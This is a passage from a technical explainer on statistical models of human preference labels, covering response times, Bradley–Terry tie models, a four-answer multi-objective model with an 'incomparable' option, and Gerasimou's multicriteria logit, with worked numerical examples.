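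The evidence from chatbot comparisons is less encouraging. In simulations, Kaufmann and colleagues' method used response times to match Bradley–Terry with 61 to 83 percent of the data, but the times recorded in MultiPref were not useful. Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that this was because they included the time spent on extra questions about strength, categories and reasons. If so, collecting other labels at the same time can make response times less useful.

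Response times also depend on reading speed, the length of the answers and how cautious the annotator is. Someone who picks A six times in ten could have a threshold of 1 and a value difference of 0.20, or a threshold of 2 and a difference of 0.10. The second combination would take four times as long. People may also choose quickly because a difference is obvious, as with a corrected spelling mistake, not because it is important.

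The way an experiment records indifference can affect response times. In Gerasimou's gift-card experiment, participants took 5.8 seconds on average to select one of two options and 7.6 seconds to indicate indifference by selecting both. They may have found it harder to decide when they selected both, but they also had to tick an extra box.

### Models with ties

If a dataset includes "equal" answers, a model has to give them a probability. Rao and Kupper (1967) added a threshold to the Bradley–Terry model, so that a person calls a tie when the perceived difference between two options falls below it. Zhang and colleagues' bell-curve reward model, trained on human labels, uses the same idea.

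Davidson (1970) instead made the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two other probabilities. As Drago and colleagues write it, if d is the score difference and ν sets how common ties are, the probabilities of "A", "B" and "equal" are proportional to

exp(d/2), exp(−d/2) and ν.

If ν is 1 and d is 0, A, B and a tie each have a probability of one third. If d is 2, the probabilities are 67 percent for A, 9 percent for B and 24 percent for a tie. Drago and colleagues cite Chen and colleagues (2025), who added both tie models to direct preference optimization. Training on tied pairs reduces performance with the standard method, but it did not when the tie models were added.

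Neither tie model can identify conflict, because both depend only on the overall difference between the two answers. If A's advantage in accuracy exactly offsets B's advantage in kindness, both models predict the same number of ties for A and B as for two identical answers.

### A model with four answers

Drago and colleagues add a separate "incomparable" answer and give every option a value on each of several objectives. Their multi-objective Bradley–Terry model works as follows for two objectives. Let d₁ be A's advantage in accuracy and d₂ its advantage in kindness, with a negative number if B is ahead. Each possible answer gets a score:

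- **A is better:** (d₁ + d₂) / 2
- **B is better:** −(d₁ + d₂) / 2
- **Equal:** α
- **Incomparable:** γ × √2 × (the standard deviation of d₁ and d₂) + β

The probability of each answer is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of all four exponentials. α and β set how readily the person says "equal" and "incomparable", and γ sets how sensitive they are to conflict. With more than two objectives, the first two scores use the sum of all the advantages, and √2 becomes the square root of the number of objectives.

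If γ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0, the model predicts:

| Advantage of A (accuracy, kindness) | A is better | B is better | Equal | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 21.5% | 21.5% | 35.5% | 21.5% |
| 3, −3 | 1.4% | 1.4% | 2.3% | 95.0% |
| 3, 3 | 88.2% | 0.2% | 7.2% | 4.4% |
| 10, 1 | 29.6% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 70.2% |

The total difference is zero in both of the first two rows, but the most likely answer changes from "equal" to "incomparable", which a tie model can't represent.

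In the last row, A is better on both objectives, yet the model predicts that the person will usually call the options incomparable. This happens because the standard deviation measures how much A's advantage varies between objectives, not whether A is better on one and worse on the other. Drago and colleagues show that, with two objectives, γ must be below about 0.71 to avoid this problem. At γ = 0.5, the probability of choosing A in the last row rises to 90.5 percent, but the probability of "incomparable" for (3, −3) falls to 70 percent. With four or more objectives, no value of γ meets all their requirements.

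Training is also harder than with Bradley–Terry, whose loss is convex in the score difference and so has no separate low points where training could get stuck. In the example, when the label is "incomparable", the differences (3, −3) and (−3, 3) both fit well, with a loss of 0.05, but the loss is 1.54 at (0, 0), halfway between them. A convex loss can't be higher at the midpoint than at both ends, so this loss isn't convex. Drago and colleagues prove that the same problem affects every model that predicts "equal" for identical options, "incomparable" for extreme conflicts, and a clear preference when one option is far better on everything.

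Drago and colleagues' guarantees therefore depend on where training stops. If training reaches the lowest possible loss, the bound on the error in the predicted answers falls with the square root of the number of comparisons, so four times as many comparisons halve it. If training stops at a local minimum with a higher loss, the bound has an extra term that grows with the share of "incomparable" answers and doesn't shrink with more data. For two objectives, they give a procedure that avoids this.

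Even perfect predictions don't fully reveal the person's values. With two objectives, the labels determine the total value of each option, but not which learned objective is accuracy and which is kindness, or how much the two objectives differ unless γ is known. With three or more, infinitely many sets of objectives can produce the same labels. The policy that is best for the total is the same under the true and learned values. With two objectives, if γ is not set too low, any policy that is best for some weighting of the learned objectives is also best for some weighting of the true ones.

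Drago and colleagues tested the model only on a simulated expert that judged routes through a five-by-five grid. From 5,000 comparisons per run, the model recovered two objectives well. When there were three, its estimates of the other two also included some of the penalty for going near obstacles. The simulated expert followed the model exactly, so the experiment can't show whether people use "incomparable" in this way.

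### Several utilities and the option to wait

Gerasimou (2020), in *The Decision-Conflict and Multicriteria Logit*, offers a simpler model for people who may put off a choice. It applies Luce's rule to each criterion separately and multiplies the results. If u₁ is an answer's value for accuracy and u₂ its value for kindness,

P(A) = u₁(A) / (u₁(A) + u₁(B)) × u₂(A) / (u₂(A) + u₂(B)).

The probability of B has the same form, and the person defers with the remaining probability. The formula follows if each criterion adds its own Gumbel errors and the person chooses an answer only when it comes first on every criterion.

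Suppose A's values for accuracy and kindness are 9 and 1, and B's are 1 and 9. The person picks each answer 9 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.1) and defers 82 percent. If A instead had 9 on both and B had 1 on both, the person would pick A 81 percent of the time and defer 18 percent.

However, someone who finds A and B equal on both criteria also defers half the time, because independent errors make the two criteria favor different answers that often. With three criteria, the figure is 75 percent. Frequent deferral therefore isn't a sure sign of conflict in this model, which has no "equal" response to help separate the two cases.

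The model also predicts how adding options changes deferral. In one of Gerasimou's examples, adding a third option similar to the first two raises deferral from 50 to 67 percent. In another, adding a clearly better third option lowers it from 68 to 35 percent. Both effects have appeared in consumer research, but Gerasimou's paper is theoretical and uses invented numbers rather than human labels.

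In both Gerasimou's model and the four-answer model, definite choices between two options follow Bradley–Terry. Conflict makes people more likely to decline to choose, but doesn't change the odds between A and B when they do choose. In the small-improvement test, if we counted only definite choices, both models would predict that the improved A beats B 90 percent of the time. If an annotator picked the improved A only 55 percent of the time, neither model would fit, but a model in which the weights on accuracy and kindness change could fit. To test both possibilities, researchers could offer a "cannot compare" button and then ask which answer the annotator would pick if they had to.
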